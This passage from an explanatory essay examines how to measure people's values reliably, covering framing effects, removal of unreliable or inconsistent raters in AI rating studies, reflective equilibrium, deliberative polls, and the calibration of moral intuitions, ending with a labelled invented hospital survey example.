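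Groups with a larger share of consistent employees, such as the better paid, also had a larger share who wanted to join. This suggests that the employees who followed the default were less keen to join than the others, which lowers the top of the range to 77.7%. If consistent and inconsistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race had the same preferences, the share of all employees who wanted to join would be 75%. It would be 69% in a model where people follow the default when they have little at stake.

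Researchers can also try to make people more consistent without changing what they prefer. Suppose they warn some participants about the wording of the disease problem, and the percentages move from 72% and 22% to 60% and 30%. Consistent people now make up 70% of participants instead of 50%, and those who always choose the certain programme make up 30% instead of 22%. So 40% of the newly consistent people (8 of the extra 20 percentage points) prefer the certain programme. The possible range for the share of all participants who prefer it also narrows, from 22–72% to 30–60%. But a warning could make people think the researcher wants a particular answer, which would affect more than their consistency.

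The fourth assumption is doubtful for moral judgements, because some people switch for no apparent reason. If a share *d* of people would switch against the trend, the range for everyone widens by *d* at each end. Half the share of verdicts that crossed the midpoint in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest is 7%. If 7% of people would switch against the trend in the disease problem, the range becomes 15% to 79%. With no limit on such switching, the range is 0% to 94%, and a majority could choose an option under each wording even though most people prefer the other one.

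The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both wordings. Some employees may be too impatient to save under either pension policy and may later regret it. Similarly, someone who gives the same answer to both versions of an imaginary disease problem might still choose differently for real patients.

### Removing unreliable raters

AI developers often try to improve ratings by removing the people who give bad ones. They have good reason to, because a rater who clicks without reading adds errors that a larger sample may not remove. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes a study of AI responses that removed about 25% of its recruits, for reasons such as failed attention checks or finishing too quickly. Whether someone passes checks like these has little to do with their opinions.

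Removing people because their ratings look unusual is riskier. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified careless or dishonest raters, or "spammers". In one, 123 people had rated 350 items for safety, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers had given opinions about their work, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues scored each rater's reliability with three standard methods, then removed the lowest scorers.

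In the safety data, two of the methods classified raters slightly better than removing nobody did, and they worked best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. In the workers' data, no method did better than removing nobody. With every method, removing more people eventually moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters.

Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time rather than answer at random. Suppose 70% of raters call each of a set of borderline prompts harmless. Someone who always clicks "harmless" without reading agrees with about 70% of the others, while someone who sincerely thinks all the prompts are harmful agrees with about 30%. A filter based on simple agreement would remove the sincere rater first.

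*The Consensus Trap* (2026) overstates its case in arguing that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent raters or labels. Clearer instructions can also increase agreement, but removing dissenters is often easier than rewriting the instructions and raises the score just as reliably.

Some filters directly target one kind of opinion. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a study of AI-generated images in which researchers flagged raters who chose "Not harmful" very often. This was a sensible reason to look closer, because the attention checks used harmless images and someone who always clicked "Not harmful" would have passed them without looking. But the rule would also flag people who sincerely find few images harmful. The researchers inspected raters' comments and timing by hand, which gave sincere raters some protection.

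Removing *inconsistent* raters has a similar problem. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent raters were also more permissive, so removing them makes the verdicts stricter. Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted how consistent they were, so this filter probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group. Nobody has shown that the filter produces a better reward model. Giving inconsistent raters less weight, instead of removing them, would also make the verdicts stricter, but by a smaller amount.

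*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes judging each rater's reliability against their own group, such as people of the same age or political outlook. The study simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority, and varied how often the two groups disagreed. As disagreement increased, standard methods got more of the minority's opinions wrong, while the new method recovered most opinions of both groups. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

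The simulation favoured the method because everyone in a group had the same true opinion about each item. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and the method would still tend to treat a dissenter within a group as careless. Researchers also have to decide in advance which groups matter.

### Considered judgements

People can sometimes correct their own answers. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that moral theories start from *considered judgements*, which people make under conditions that favour good judgement. He excluded judgements people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

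Some evidence supports excluding hesitant judgements. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments, finds that the order of cases affects borderline judgements more than clear ones. But people can be wrong about how settled their views are, as the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied apparently were about the trolley problem. Excluding people with a personal interest also has a drawback, since a survey on disability benefits that left out disabled people would miss those who know most about the subject.

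The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes Rawls's method of that name as testing beliefs against one another and revising them until they cohere. Suppose someone approves of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man, and explains this with the principle that nobody may use a person's body to save others. If she also approves of flipping the switch in the loop version, where the one person's body stops the trolley, she has to give up either that verdict or the principle. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival moral theories and relevant facts, which could include the evidence on framing.

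*Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) compares reflective equilibrium to ordinary science, where researchers build a theory to fit their observations and dismiss some that don't fit as noise. Which dismissals seem plausible depends partly on the theory, so two people who start with different theories may throw out different judgements and never agree. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that considered judgements are credible to begin with, and that comparing them with background theories and other people's beliefs clears them of bias. This comparison should help with biases that other people lack, but much less with those that nearly everyone shares.

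A person who spends a month reconciling her beliefs may end up with values she didn't have before, so her final answer is good evidence of what she now endorses, but not of what produced her first answer.

### What discussion changes

*Deliberative polls* give a random sample of the public a chance to think an issue through. In the format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, people answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The first, held in Britain in 1994, was about crime. The share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight it fell from 57% to 38%.

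People who change their answers may not have changed their values. Someone who wants less crime could stop supporting prison after hearing that it works less well than they thought. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask separately what people want to achieve and what they think would achieve it.

Discussion seems to matter most where people had no firm opinion before. In a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut, researchers randomly varied which of two local issues groups discussed first. Discussion changed opinions on sharing tax revenue between towns, an unfamiliar subject, but had little effect on opinions about a well-known dispute over expanding an airport. This is consistent with people forming their views on tax revenue during the event.

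Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that, after deliberative polls, more participants ranked policies in ways that fit a single shared scale, such as left to right. Discussion may therefore help people organise their opinions, but this doesn't show that the opinions last. To test that, researchers would need to question participants and non-participants twice after the poll, some weeks apart, and see whether the participants changed their answers less often.

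Deliberation is also a way of eliciting judgements, and the choice of briefing, experts and group members can introduce errors that participants share. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, groups of mostly like-minded people discussed climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions, and liberal groups became more liberal while conservative groups became more conservative. Deliberative polls use moderators and mix people with different views partly to prevent this, but a slanted briefing could still influence every group. Organisers could check for this by randomly assigning groups to briefings written by rival teams.

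### Checking one method against another

Agreement between two methods is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. Suppose a survey favours policy A 80% of the time when most people value what A achieves, and 40% of the time when they don't. A result in favour of A doubles the odds that most people value what it achieves. A second method that also favours A doubles the odds again if it is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the survey's. If the survey's errors come from its wording, repeating it in the same words adds almost no evidence.

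Goldin and Reck's pension study includes a check of this kind. Employees could keep the company's contributions only if they stayed for two years. In groups where more of the consistent employees wanted to join the plan, more employees stayed that long, and the correlation was very strong. This fits the idea that many who declined expected to leave soon. The evidence is not conclusive, because low pay could make people both reluctant to save and likely to leave.

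Cummins doubts that anything similar is possible for intuitions about what is right. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins starts from Galileo's telescope. When critics suggested that the mountains Galileo saw on the moon came from the instrument, the proper reply was to point it at objects of known size and shape. Calibrating moral intuitions in the same way would require access to moral truth that doesn't depend on intuition. Cummins thinks only a fully worked-out moral theory could provide this, and anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions.

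Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail this standard too. An eye test relies on the eyesight of the person giving it, so somewhere in the chain of testers there must be someone whose eyes nobody has tested. Yet it would be absurd to conclude from this that sight is not a source of knowledge.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that we can check sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could check one another. Irikefe objects that touch needs calibrating too. But if a table both looks and feels as if it has a corner, it would be a strange coincidence for both senses to be wrong in the same way, even if nobody has calibrated either. Two moral intuitions, by contrast, may agree only because they come from the same psychological process.

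Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues gave a more promising reply in 2012, arguing that an instrument need not be calibrated on every case. People can test it on cases they already know about, then use an understanding of how it works to justify trusting it elsewhere. Weinberg and colleagues thought philosophers didn't yet have what they needed to do this for intuitions, but Irikefe disagrees. He argues that we reliably judge everyday acts as kind or cruel, and that we use the same abilities to judge philosophical cases that could easily happen in the actual world.

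This argument assumes that people who are reliable about easy cases are also reliable about hard ones. The evidence on order effects suggests otherwise, because changing the order in which cases are presented affects judgements about borderline cases most. It also assumes that everyday moral judgements are correct, which Cummins could ask Irikefe to prove.

Cummins's objection is weaker if the question is what people value. Researchers can compare someone's answer with what they say later, what they do and what they give up. None of these shows a person's values directly, since interpreting them requires assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But they can be wrong for different reasons, so agreement among them is evidence of what the person values.

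### What to report instead of one average

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the public thinks younger patients should have priority for donated organs. Half of the respondents read that younger patients would move up the waiting list, and the other half that older patients would move down it. A week later, some respondents answer the same version again. Others decide whether the researchers should give a real £10 to a charity for children or to one for older people. Here are some invented results:

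| What the researchers report | Result |
|---|---|
| Support when younger patients "move up" | 68% |
| Support when older patients "move down" | 44% |
| Support among consistent people | 58% |
| Range for everyone, if the wording pushes people only one way | 44–68% |
| Changed their answer to the same wording after a week | 14% |
| Range for everyone, if 7% would switch against the trend | 37–75% |
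| Chose the children's charity | 62% of supporters, 48% of opponents |

The researchers should also say how many people they removed, on what grounds, and what the results would have been otherwise.

Similar checks are affordable for AI ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, either in a later session or after at least 20 other items, and showing different raters alternative wordings of 10–15% of items. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15–20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers almost at random but too few to rank the other raters by consistency. A rater who changes 14% of answers in the long run could change anywhere from none to five of 20.

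In the hospital's survey, support for giving younger patients priority averages 56% overall, but the majority disappears when the question mentions older patients moving down. The hospital therefore could not honestly claim that most of the public supports the rule. Still, the answers are not just noise, because most people give the same answer a week later and supporters are somewhat more likely to choose the children's charity.
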